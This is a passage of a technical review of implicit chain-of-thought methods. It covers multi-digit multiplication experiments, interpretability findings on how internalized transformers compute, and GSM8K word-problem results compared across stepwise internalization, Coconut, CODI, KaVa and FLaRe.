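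Every experiment was also limited to a single H100 GPU and to 24 hours or 200 epochs, whichever came first. An 11 × 11 run has to process about twice as many tokens as a 9 × 9 run before all the steps are removed, and Deng and colleagues don't mention whether it ran out of time. The obvious next step would be a slower schedule, since they found that lower values of Δ make training more stable. At 4 tokens per epoch, 11 × 11 would take 92 epochs, which is within the 200-epoch limit but might take more than 24 hours.

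Taken together, the evidence favours a limit of training over a limit of the network, but one result could mean that the network is too small. Deng and colleagues tried a different format for the steps, which adds up the partial products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, instead of adding them one after another. It reached 95% on 9 × 9 and, like the first format, failed on 11 × 11. However, both formats ran under the same compute limit, and in both the steps get longer with the number of digits, so a limit of training could also explain the shared failure.

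### The claim of 20 digits

In July 2024, two months after the paper, Deng announced on his homepage that a 12-layer GPT-2 could multiply 20-digit numbers with 99.5% accuracy. In the abstract of an October 2025 talk, *Implicit Chain-of-Thought*, he made the slightly weaker claim that the method enables GPT-2 Small to do this with "up to 99.5% accuracy".

If the claim is right, it settles the question about 11 × 11, because a network of the same size can multiply numbers almost twice as long. But neither announcement gives the number of test problems, the removal schedule, the training time or the number of runs that failed. The repository contains training data for every length from 12 to 20 digits, but no trained models beyond 11 digits. Deng also released a public demo, *Predicting Multiplication with GPT-2*, which shows the internalized model next to a no-CoT and an explicit-CoT model,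 and put the weights of an 18-digit model online as *gpt2-implicit-cot-multiplication-18-digits*. The weights file is 498 MB, which is the right size for GPT-2 Small at four bytes per weight. Anyone who doubts the claim can therefore test the models.

According to the repository, the demo model was also trained on a mix of problem lengths so that it could handle all of them, whereas each model in the paper was trained on a single length. The earlier 14-digit method also mixed lengths, and Deng and colleagues had listed not needing such specially mixed data as an advantage of their own approach. So the 20-digit result, if it holds, can't be credited to stepwise removal alone, because the short problems may have taught the model much of what it needed for the long ones.

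In the paper's format, the steps of a 20 × 20 problem take 1,214 tokens, more than the 1,024 a standard GPT-2 can process at a time. Deng presumably changed the format or the model to get around this limit, but neither announcement describes how.

### Replications

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. They trained a much smaller network, with 2 layers and 4 attention heads per layer, on 4 × 4 multiplication. It started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, so its ability could not have come from earlier training on text. With 80,800 training problems and 8 tokens removed per epoch, it reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 test problems after 13 epochs. The same network trained without the steps got about 1%, and so did a network with 12 layers and 8 heads. Bai and colleagues wanted a model small enough to analyze how it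 multiplies, and this was the smallest that worked.

Their result confirms that gradual removal works on 4 × 4 multiplication outside the original set-up, and with a tenth of the data. But Deng and Shieber are co-authors, so the confirmation isn't independent, and it doesn't cover the longer numbers where the method is most impressive.

Tsilivis and colleagues, none of whom worked on the 2024 paper, used the same left-to-right removal on a different kind of task, tracking the state of a simple machine over 15 to 25 steps. They ran every configuration with 30 random seeds, which Deng and colleagues had not done. Each run either learned the task or did no better than chance, so their paper reports the share of successful runs instead of average accuracy. The two 9 × 9 seeds in Deng's appendix follow the same pattern. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 9 × 9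 result or the 20 × 20 claim.

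## What happens inside a model that has learned multiplication this way

To find out what stepwise internalization changes inside a network, Bai and colleagues compared two 2-layer networks with 4 attention heads per layer, each of which looks up information from earlier tokens separately. One had learned 4 × 4-digit multiplication through gradual removal of the chain-of-thought steps. The other had standard fine-tuning and got only about 1% of products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct, or six to seven of the eight in each product. Training it for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference.

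### One number per column

Call the digits of the two factors a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, and those of the product c₀ to c₇, with the lowest digit first. In long multiplication, the product of a_i and b_j belongs to column i + j. Each column needs only four quantities:

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1), with r_(−1) = 0

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Here s_k is the sum of the digit products in column k, r_k is the carry into the next column, and ĉ_k is the running sum a person has just before writing a digit. The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 8331 × 5015, the digits from right to left are 1, 3, 3, 8 and 5, 1, 0, 5, and the first four columns are as follows.

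| Column k | Digit products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |

The remaining running sums are 27, 17, 41 and 4, so the model has to write 5 6 9 9 7 7 1 4, which is 41,779,965 in the usual order.

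These running sums never appear in the written steps, which go row by row: 8331 × 5 = 41655, 8331 × 10 = 83310, their total 124965, and so on. A network that repeated its training text internally would hold those rows in its hidden states.

Each digit of the answer depends on every digit product in its own column and in all lower columns. Unrolling the carries makes this visible:

ĉ_k = ⌊s_k + s_(k−1)/10 + s_(k−2)/100 + …⌋

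For column 3 this gives 48 + 1.8 + 0.16 + 0.005 = 49.965, which rounds down to 49. Each column counts for a tenth as much as the one above it. Bai and colleagues call these links long-range dependencies and conclude that the internalized network has learned them but the other network has not.

### Digit swaps, probes and stored products

In the first test, the researchers replaced one digit of a question at random and measured how much the network's score for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for each pair of question and answer digits. In the internalized network, question digits affect answer digits as the arithmetic requires. In the network with standard fine-tuning, the early question digits don't affect the middle answer digits as they should, so this network writes those digits without using all the information they depend on.

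Bai and colleagues then trained linear probes to read ĉ_k from the second layer's hidden state, between attention and the feedforward module. For columns 2 to 6, the probes came much closer to the true running sum in the internalized network. However, a probe can find a number that the network holds but never uses, and the paper doesn't test whether changing ĉ_k inside the network changes the answer accordingly.

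The attention patterns show where the model gets the digit products it sums. At each position, a first-layer head attends to only two digits, one from each factor, so the hidden state there stores information about their product. When the model later writes an answer digit, the second-layer heads attend to the positions that store the products it needs. Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree.

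To produce c₂ in the example, the network must compute 19. Two second-layer heads read mainly from b₀, b₂, b₃, a delimiter, c₀ and c₁. At b₀, the first layer has paired a₂ with b₀ (3 × 5). At b₂, one first-layer head has paired a₁ with b₁ (3 × 1) and another has paired a₀ with b₂ (1 × 0). At c₀, the same two first-layer heads have retrieved the pairs for column 1, 3 × 5 and 1 × 1, which supply the carry. The only remaining product, a₀b₀, has a weight of one hundredth in this column, and Bai and colleagues are not sure how the network obtains it.

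So the hidden work is spread over the input, as Deng and colleagues suspected in 2024 without examining a model's internals. The network organizes that work by column, although its training text goes by row. Bai and colleagues report no probes for the row products, so the network could hold those as well, but they would have no obvious use in a 2-layer network that fetches digit pairs and adds them up by column.

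Models trained without written steps can also store products early. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, trained networks of GPT-2 Small's size from random weights on 10 million multiplication problems with no written steps. In a variant called myopic training, an error at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions, so each position learns only to predict its own next token and not to prepare anything for later ones. When factors of up to five digits were padded with zeros to ten digits, ordinary training reached 99% accuracy on 5 × 5 problems and myopic training reached 5%. Padding to five digits instead lowered the ordinary network's accuracy but raised the myopic one's to 39%. The ordinary network seems to use the extra zeros as places to compute.

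In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) ran a causal test, which the probes do not provide, on a different model. This model has 6 layers and 4.8 million weights, learned 4 × 4 multiplication without written steps, and writes the highest digit first, with a separate space token before each digit. They took two problems with matching column sums but different carries and copied the hidden state at the space before one digit from one problem into the other. For column 3, copying the state after the fifth layer produced the digit implied by the carry in the problem it came from in 84% of cases. When they varied the difference between the carries, the digit shifted by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

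This experiment cannot separate the carry from the running sum ĉ_k because the column sums match. Either way, the result supports the view that the network relies on the quantity Bai and colleagues probed for. The test worked less well for columns 4 to 6. The carry into column 4 first appears at the space before the next higher digit, which the network writes earlier and which also depends on that carry.

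### How the network represents digits

Bai and colleagues also looked at the shapes that the hidden states form. Suppose a first-layer head gives a share α of its attention to a_i and the rest to b_j. Ignoring position, its output is

α A_i + (1 − α) B_j,

where A_i and B_j are the vectors the head produces for the two digits. Ten possible vectors for each digit make 100 possible outputs, and each is a point of one set added to a point of the other. The mathematical name for such a set is a Minkowski sum. In a plot it looks like ten clusters, one for each value of a_i, and each cluster is a small copy of the whole arrangement, spread out by b_j.

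Such a vector identifies the two digits but does not contain their product, since adding vectors cannot turn 3 and 5 into 15. A later part of the network must compute the product, and Bai and colleagues do not trace where this happens. The sum is useful only if it differs for different pairs. If the digits were evenly spaced along a line and the head split its attention equally, 3 and 5 would give the same sum as 4 and 4, even though their products are 15 and 16.

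The internalized network avoids this by arranging the digits on circles. Its digit vectors are close to combinations of three waves, called Fourier features: one repeats every ten digits, one repeats every five, and one alternates between even and odd. The first works like a ten-hour clock, which also suits the last step of the calculation, because 9, 19 and 49 all fall at the same hour and the digit to write is 9 for each of them.

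A constant and these waves, six terms in all, account for a median of 99% of the variation in the final hidden states, 95% in the output weights of the last feedforward module and 84% in the digit embeddings (the vectors the network assigns to the digits on input). The same six terms would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers on average, so the 99% is strong evidence and the 84% is weaker. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining waves, but this is guaranteed because ten terms can reproduce any ten numbers.

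In three dimensions, the final hidden states form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, so that each digit n sits opposite n + 5. The other network shows no obvious pattern in the same plot. But the plot is for c₂, a digit that network does eventually learn. Since it can apparently produce c₂ correctly without the prism, the missing geometry probably doesn't cause the failure.

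Satariyan and colleagues found a similar layout in their model, with the digits on a circle in the embeddings. They also found a separate ring for the carry. At the space before a middle digit, the hidden state's angle on this ring corresponds to the size of the incoming carry. In the last layer, the hidden states are no longer ordered by carry and instead cluster by the digit the network is about to write.

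### Why standard fine-tuning stalls

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each answer digit during standard fine-tuning. The loss for c₀, c₁ and c₇ drops to nearly zero almost at once, and c₂ follows later. The network never learns the middle digits, c₃ to c₆, which account for all of the remaining loss when it plateaus. Their 12-layer network stalls in the same way. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a related pattern in the easier task of multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit, where transformers learn each answer digit semi-independently.

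The order in which the network learns the answer's digits fits the number of products in each column, which rises from one to four and falls again, better than it fits distance in the text. The network learns c₀ immediately, even though writing it requires looking back to a₀, the first token of the question. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in combining many separate digits at once, which makes "long-range" a slightly misleading name for it.

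Bai and colleagues call the plateau a local optimum, meaning a set of weights that no small change improves. They do not derive why the network gets stuck there. One possible reason is that the last digit of a sum of four products is hard to predict from only three of them. If a network has learned every product in column 3 of the example except a₀b₃ = 5, it gets 44 instead of 49 and writes 4 instead of 9. Learning one more product therefore barely lowers the loss until the network has learned all four.

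### A loss that predicts the running sum

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues gave the standard network a second training target. At each of the eight answer positions, a linear readout z_k from two of the second-layer heads has to predict ĉ_k, and training minimizes

L = L_LM + λ · (average of (z_k − ĉ_k)²),

where L_LM is the usual loss on the answer tokens and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The 2-layer network then learns 4 × 4 multiplication with 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written step. It learns the outer digits first, then works inwards, and c₅ comes last. It also forms an attention tree much like that of the internalized network, and one of its heads looks at all the digits it needs at the same time.

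This target lets the network make gradual progress on an all-or-nothing problem. The four products in column 3 come from different digits, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their sum, and the squared error falls each time the network learns another one. This explanation fits the result, but Bai and colleagues did not test it. They also report no control in which the readout has to predict some other intermediate number, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the running sum itself matters or any good intermediate target would work.

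All three networks have the same architecture, and two of them store intermediate results. They differ only in their training signal, so learning multiplication did not require a larger or different network. This contradicts the UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the research, which attributes the failure to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve intermediate results. The training signal gives the network a lot of help, since a program computes eight correct intermediate numbers for every training problem. The method uses no chain-of-thought text, but it still supervises the steps. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix works only for this task.

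### Answer-only training that works

Several transformers have learned the dependencies that multiplication needs through gradient descent on the answer tokens alone, so the diagnosis that this training fails to find them does not hold in every case.

One is the 2-billion-weight MathGLM, which Bai and colleagues cite as a model that plateaus at 95% on 4 × 4. A model that gets 95% of whole products right must also get the middle digits right at least 95% of the time. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, MathGLM models with 100 million, 500 million and 2 billion weights scored 80%, 90% and 95% on 4 × 4 and 56%, 60% and 90% on 5 × 5, all without written steps. Even the smallest did far better than Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network did at its plateau.

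A network of GPT-2 Small's size can learn to multiply much longer numbers with the right data. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, devised the 14-digit method that Deng and colleagues cite. They trained the network from random weights for 300 epochs on 300,000 problems, drawing the length of each factor at random. They also padded every number with zeros to the same length and wrote the product lowest digit first. With factors of up to five digits, the network got 8% on 4 × 4 with neither change, 28% with the reversed product, 73% with padding and 100% with both. With factors of up to 15 digits, it was nearly perfect up to 12 × 12 and got 95% on 14 × 14 and 84% on 15 × 15. They tested only 100 problems for each pair of lengths, so a network that scored 100% could still have an error rate of a few percent.

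The short problems are essential. When Shen, Bubeck and colleagues removed all one-digit factors from training data with factors of up to ten digits, accuracy on 4 × 4-digit multiplication fell to 0%, even with both format changes. When one-digit factors appeared a fifth as often as each other length, accuracy was 100% on 4 × 4 but still 0% on 10 × 10. When they appeared two fifths as often, accuracy on 10 × 10 reached 97%.

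With a one-digit factor, each column contains only one product, so the network can learn digit products and carrying before it has to add several products together. Padding puts short problems in the same positions as long ones, so the same rule applies to both. Like gradual removal, the mixture therefore lets the network progress from easy to hard in small steps.

Connecting the easy cases to the hard ones helps further. In another experiment, without padding, they replaced a third of the training problems with problems whose second factor has one digit, and accuracy on 5 × 5 reached 17%. When they instead filled that third with a new operation, written %, which multiplies the first number by only the last digit of the second, accuracy rose to 98%. The new operation gives the network the first row of the long multiplication as a separate problem. With factors of up to six digits, though,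 5 × 5 accuracy was 1% even with the new operation.

Deng and colleagues trained each of their models on a single length. Bai and colleagues say they follow the same set-up, so their standard network would never have seen the easy cases. This is probably a large part of why answer-only training failed for them and succeeded elsewhere. The successful network also trained for longer, on 90 million examples (300 epochs of 300,000 problems) compared with fewer than 5 million (60 epochs of 80,800). But Shen, Bubeck and colleagues' network in the plain format trained for just as long as the successful one and got 8%.

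The format can also matter even when the data stays the same. Satariyan and colleagues scored 89%, 80% and 78% on 4 × 4 multiplication in three runs with a space token between digits, and 1% in a single run without it. They suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit. Without spaces, the same hidden state has to represent one digit and predict another. They have not yet tested this against other explanations, such as the general benefit of extra positions. Spaces are not necessary, since the internalized network of Bai and colleagues writes its digits without them.

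The table compares these networks. None of them writes intermediate steps when it answers, and only the one with the running-sum loss was trained to predict intermediate results.

| Network | Training problems | Format or extra loss | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2 layers | 80,800 | plain | 1% | not tested |
| Same network | 80,800 | running-sum loss | 99% | not tested |
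| Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 808,000 | plain | 29% | 1% |
| Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, GPT-2 Small's size | 300,000 | mixed lengths | 8% | 1% |
| Same network | 300,000 | mixed lengths, zero-padding, reversed product | 100% | 100% |
| Wu, Morris and Levine, GPT-2 Small's size | 10 million | mixed lengths, zero-padding to ten digits, reversed numbers | 100% | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, 6 layers | 1 million | no space between digits | 1% | not tested |
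| Same network | 1 million | space between digits | 89% | not tested |

No one seems to have mapped the attention of a network that learned from mixed lengths, so it is unclear whether such a network builds the same tree of stored products. The myopic-training result suggests that it at least computes some information at earlier positions for later use.

### Is the layout of the digits to blame?

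In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejects the diagnosis on different grounds, arguing that long-range dependency comes from writing the digits in a single row and requiring the network to produce each output in a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself. With a different layout and a network that can repeat its computation, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring values.

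Wei's construction multiplies two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell at row i and column j starts with the product of bits a_i × b_j. At each step, every value moves one row down and one column to the left until it reaches the first column, so all products with the same i + j end up in the same row. The first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. The product of two n-bit numbers is ready after about n + 2 steps. A neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly, learned this with 321 weights. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it got every test problem right up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

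The starting grid already contains all the digit products, so the network only has to shift, add and carry. Each training example is a single step that pairs a random intermediate grid with the correct next grid, which is denser supervision than a written chain of thought provides. The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, so the method gives little evidence about answering with a fixed number of layers. Wei acknowledges the restriction to binary, and expects decimal carries to need a more elaborate encoding but to stay local.

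The layout alone does not explain the difficulty either. Wei trained a small transformer with 6,625 weights on the same grid in the same way. It predicted single steps perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when it had to apply the rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei concludes that layout and architecture have to match and cannot be judged separately.

This account mainly concerns length generalization, the ability to multiply numbers longer than any in training. It gives a reason why transformers do this poorly and why written steps help, since each written token gives the network another round of computation. It does not explain why one 2-layer transformer fails at 4 × 4 multiplication while an identical one succeeds, because both receive the same row of digits and have the same number of layers. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity for multiplication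 at a fixed length. The dependencies that Bai and colleagues describe are real at a fixed length, and whether a network learns them depends on the examples, the format and the training loss.

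## Grade-school word problems

A network that has learned long multiplication can use the same lookups for every question, because the procedure never changes. In a word problem, the model first has to work out the procedure from the text. Deng and colleagues tested both of their methods on GSM8K, which has about 7,000 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In one of them, Meena bakes 5 dozen cookies. She sells 2 dozen to her teacher and 7 to Brock, Katy buys twice as many as Brock, and the question is how many are left. The solution takes five equations:

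5 × 12 = 60, 2 × 12 = 24, 7 × 2 = 14, 24 + 7 + 14 = 45, 60 − 45 = 15.

### The augmented training set

In 2023, Deng and colleagues concluded from early experiments that implicit CoT needed far more than 7,000 training problems. They prompted GPT-4 80,000 times, each time showing it five random training problems and asking for five new ones. They then removed any of the 400,000 results that had a broken format or whose last equation did not give the stated answer. About 378,000 problems remained after they set aside a validation set. Most later work on the subject uses this dataset, called GSM8K-Aug.

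The filter removes only solutions that contradict themselves, so a wrong solution that ends in the stated answer stays in the data. GPT-4's problems are a little shorter than the real ones. The median question has 40 tokens in the training set and 53 in the test set, and the median length of the steps is 19 and 24 tokens, respectively.

The steps to be internalized are bare equations like those above. Deng and colleagues removed the words because longer chains seemed to need more layers. This shortened the steps from a median of 59 tokens to about 20, less than a tenth of the length of the steps for a 9 × 9-digit multiplication. If length were the main difficulty, the word problems should be much easier than that multiplication.

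### Accuracy

The table shows the share of test problems each model got right, as Deng and colleagues reported in 2024. The last column shows the fraction of the accuracy gap between no CoT and explicit CoT that stepwise internalization closed.

| Model | No CoT | Hidden-state distillation (ICoT-KD) | Stepwise internalization (ICoT-SI) | Explicit CoT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
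| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not trained | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | not trained | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Stepwise internalization scores 10 to 13 points higher than hidden-state distillation on the same networks. It matched explicit CoT on multiplication, but it never does on word problems. The gap with explicit CoT may be slightly wider than the table shows, because the explicit scores for GPT-2 match those from 2023, when the model wrote full sentences. Shen and colleagues later got 44.1% from GPT-2 Small with bare equations and 34.8% with sentences.

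### Why short chains are hard to internalize

In Meena's problem, once the schedule has removed the first four equations, the model has to write 60 − 45 = 15 straight after the question. To write the 45, it must work out 2 × 12 + 7 + 2 × 7 in a single pass. Once the schedule has also removed the 60 and the 45, the model has to finish the whole calculation before it writes 15.

Producing the answer is easier in multiplication, because the first digit of the product depends on a single pair of digits and each later digit gets its own forward pass. The median GSM8K answer is one token plus an end marker, so the model can't continue the hidden work while writing it. Deng and colleagues did not test whether this matters, for example by making the model write a few neutral tokens before the answer.

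An experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty lies in setting up the equations. They trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results, such as "20, 7, 27", and then the answer, so the model had to choose the numbers and operations for each result internally. It scored 34.0%, about 10 points below the model that wrote full equations, whereas internalizing everything lowers the score by 14 points. Adding the operators to the text raised the score only to 35.7%. The test was designed to check whether Shen and colleagues' own method amounted to writing such results, not to locate the difficulty, and the 14-point figure combines scores from two groups. Still, the result fits the view that working out what to calculate takes up much of what a single pass can do.

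Poor understanding of the question can't fully explain the gap between the implicit and explicit models, because both read the same question. It does limit both models, since GPT-2 Small gets most problems wrong even when it writes out its steps. But the explicit model can also reread the question after each result before choosing the next calculation.

Another explanation is that a problem often has several valid solutions. This hurt hidden-state distillation, which needed the mixture technique to avoid averaging the teacher's states. Stepwise internalization has no vectors to average, but a weaker form of the problem returns when half the steps are gone. If the text might have begun with 30 + 25 or 25 + 30 and the first number is missing, the model can only guess whether 25 or 30 comes next. A wrong guess raises the loss, but both texts lead to 55. No one seems to have tested whether this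 hurts stepwise removal. The nearest evidence is from *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), which trained a model that reasons in continuous vectors. Adding 216,000 alternative solutions to its training data raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%.

Deng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their models had too few layers for the number of steps. GPT-2 Medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 Small, yet stepwise internalization improved Medium by 18 points and Small by 17. This is weak evidence against the idea, because Medium also has more weights.

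The models may also memorize training problems, since each answer is only one token long. The 2023 system did overfit on this data. Deng and colleagues do not report training accuracy for the 2024 models, which would show whether they overfit too.

### Phi-3 and the reruns on newer models

Phi-3 has the best score in the table with written steps, but without them it does worse than GPT-2 Medium, which is about a tenth of its size. Phi-3's 3-point gain over no CoT could be chance, since the difference between two scores on 1,319 problems has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Deng and colleagues offer no explanation.

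The removal schedule may explain Phi-3's weaker result. For both Phi-3 and Mistral, training removed 8 step tokens per epoch, then dropped all the remaining ones once the schedule reached 39. The written steps were gone in under five epochs, after about 1.8 million examples, compared with 25 million for 9 × 9-digit multiplication. A solution with 60 step tokens would lose its last 22 in a single step. But Mistral gained 13 points on the same schedule, so the schedule would have to suit Mistral and not Phi-3. Deng and colleagues tested different removal speeds only on 7 × 7-digit multiplication.

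Phi-3 might also have memorized answers to GSM8K problems before this training, which would raise its no-CoT score and leave less to gain. But that score is not unusually high, since Qwen2.5-0.5B, an eighth of Phi-3's size, gets between 27% and 32% without CoT after training on the same data.

Later reruns make Mistral's 13-point gain look like the outlier, rather than Phi-3's result. Ouali and colleagues ran the official stepwise-internalization code on three newer models, removing 8 tokens per epoch over 20 epochs. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 32.9% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 35.0% to 36.5% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 39.2% to 42.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. Only the Qwen gain is clearly larger than sampling error, and it would shrink to about 1.4 points against another group's no-CoT run on the same model, which scored 31.5%.

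Newer models may already have learned to do the one or two hidden steps that internalization teaches, because their pretraining included a lot of mathematics. GPT-2 started at 13% and had more to learn. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation, because it started at 38% and still gained a lot, but no one appears to have repeated that run.

An earlier rerun by Shen and colleagues went much worse. Stepwise internalization got 19.0% on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 30.9% with no CoT. Kuzina, Pioro and colleagues (2025) copied the 19.0% figure into their comparison in *KaVa*, and *SIM-CoT* (2025) lists the same score in its results table, so all three papers seem to report the same training run. Ouali and colleagues got nearly twice that accuracy from the same model with the same learning rate and the same number of tokens removed per epoch.

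The batch size may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues list batches of 128 problems for all their experiments, while Ouali and colleagues used 32. If the larger batch applied to this run, the model had about 376 weight updates to adapt to each removed token, compared with about 1,500 in the rerun. Shen and colleagues also list LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them, as a setting for every experiment. No one has tested either difference separately.

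Ouali and colleagues warn that reproductions of the same method differ by up to nine points. Explicit CoT on Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, scored 50.6% in one paper and 59.7% in their own run. A gain of two or three points from internalization therefore means little when one group measured the baseline and another measured the method.

### Sentences, larger numbers and reworded problems

Stepwise internalization depends heavily on the compact format of the steps. When Shen and colleagues trained on the same solutions written as sentences, GPT-2 scored 3.2%, compared with 19.1% for no CoT, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 15.2%. They attribute this to the longer text, which averages about 62 tokens for GPT-2 instead of 25. Length alone is an odd explanation, since the same network internalized 246 tokens of multiplication. An overly fast schedule does not explain the GPT-2 result well either, because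 that run removed only 4 tokens per epoch over 100 epochs. The sentences do contain many words that don't affect the answer, and after each removal the model still has to predict whichever of them come next.

Three other test sets measure how well the learned ability generalizes. GSM8K-Hard has the same questions as GSM8K but with larger numbers. SVAMP has 1,000 short problems with varied wording, and nearly half include numbers that the solution doesn't need. MultiArith has 180 easier multi-step problems. The table gives accuracy with no CoT and after stepwise internalization, for models trained only on GSM8K-Aug. The GPT-2 scores come from Shen and colleagues and the others from Ouali and colleagues.

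| Model | GSM8K-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.3% → 5.7% | 16.4% → 29.4% | 41.1% → 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% → 7.4% | 38.5% → 41.0% | 57.8% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.4% → 8.4% | 38.1% → 40.8% | 67.8% → 72.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% → 9.6% | 56.7% → 50.7% | 96.7% → 91.1% |

GPT-2's gains carry over to SVAMP and MultiArith, so they don't come only from learning the style of its training problems. On Llama-3.2-3B, the method gained 3 points on GSM8K but lost 6 on SVAMP and nearly 6 on MultiArith. Each figure comes from a single run, and the MultiArith loss is only ten problems, but the SVAMP loss is too large to be sampling error. Internalization may have fitted the larger model more closely to GSM8K-style questions at the expense of others.

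Every method is less accurate when the problems use larger numbers. Llama-3.2-3B falls from 72.4% to 20.8% with explicit CoT and from 42.1% to 9.6% after internalization. The questions are worded the same, so these losses must come from the arithmetic, which these models do poorly with large numbers whether or not they write out the equations.

### Comparison with continuous-vector methods

Most later attempts to shorten reasoning on GSM8K keep a few extra forward passes. The one most similar to stepwise internalization is Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, which feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. Coconut takes its training schedule from stepwise internalization. Stage k replaces the first k written steps with k continuous vectors (or a fixed multiple of k), and the optimizer resets between stages. The vectors are trained only to help predict the remaining text, not to encode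 the missing steps.

CODI relies on its hidden-state matching loss instead of the gradual schedule, because Shen and colleagues suspect that errors from one stage carry over into the next. KaVa extends this matching to the continuous vectors themselves. Attention stores a key and a value for every token it can look up later. KaVa compresses the keys and values stored for the written steps, then trains 24 continuous vectors to reproduce the compressed version. FLaRe, by Ouali and colleagues, refines random noise into eight vectors over up to 40 passes.

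The table compares these methods on GSM8K, using scores that Ouali and colleagues collected. They ran most of the methods themselves but took the KaVa scores and one CODI score from the original papers. FLaRe was also trained on additional solutions and 100,000 more questions, so its comparison with the others is not quite even.

| Method | What comes before the answer | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
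|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | nothing | 27.3% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Stepwise internalization | nothing | 32.9% | 36.5% | 42.1% |
| Coconut | vectors fed back one at a time | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| CODI | 6 vectors fed back one at a time | 39.1% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| KaVa | 24 vectors refined in parallel | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| FLaRe | 8 vectors refined from noise | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Explicit CoT | written equations | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% |

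Although Coconut can compute over several passes in sequence, it scores below stepwise internalization on the two smaller models and 3 points above it on Llama-3.2-3B. The published scores on GPT-2 are 34.1% for Coconut and 30.1% for stepwise internalization. Extra passes therefore add little accuracy when the training schedule stays the same. Ouali and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the answer by changing one number in a question and inserting the model's vectors for the changed question into its run on the original. The answer followed the inserted vectors in 7% of cases for Coconut and 32% for CODI, compared with 97% for written steps. The rates for Coconut and CODI are low partly because the models fail many problems, so some of the vectors were already wrong. Even so, Coconut seems to get most of its answers straight from the question, which makes it more like an internalized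 model than its design suggests.

Accuracy also depends on the training signal. Without its matching loss, CODI scores only 24.5% on GPT-2, less than stepwise internalization, even though CODI uses six extra passes. DART uses a similar loss but pairs it with filler tokens, which the model reads in a single pass. It scores 42.6% on Llama-3.2-1B, where CODI scores 55.6%. The two groups' baselines are close enough that most of this 13-point difference probably comes from the serial passes.

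A model that does the steps internally is still faster than one that writes them out. On GPT-2, CODI takes 0.062 seconds per problem, compared with 0.17 for writing the equations and 0.035 for answering directly.

### Direct answers since 2024

Deng and colleagues highlighted in 2024 that Mistral 7B, at 51%, outperformed GPT-4, which scored 44% when it had to answer at once. This comparison is now only of historical interest, and it was uneven because Mistral had trained on 378,000 problems written by GPT-4, while GPT-4 saw five examples in its prompt. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had also wondered whether GPT-4's score came from its scale or from test problems in its training data. The two papers disagree on one prompted baseline. GPT-3.5 without steps scores 28.1% in the 2023 paper and 3% in the 2024 paper, although the other scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 match.

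*Token Signature* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a commercial model since superseded, got 53.9% without written steps and 85.1% with them. Its score without steps was higher than the internalized Mistral's, though it had only general training and no fine-tuning for direct answers on this benchmark.

Mistral's 51% still seems to be the best published GSM8K score among standard transformers that train on written steps and then answer directly. The best result from 2025 is DART's 42.6%, which relies on filler tokens. Without them, DART does about as well as stepwise internalization on the same model. The best result from 2026 is 42.1%, which Ouali and colleagues got with stepwise internalization on Llama-3.2-3B. Both models are much smaller than Mistral, and no one seems to have tried either method on a newer model of Mistral's size.

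## Arithmetic chains with reordered statements

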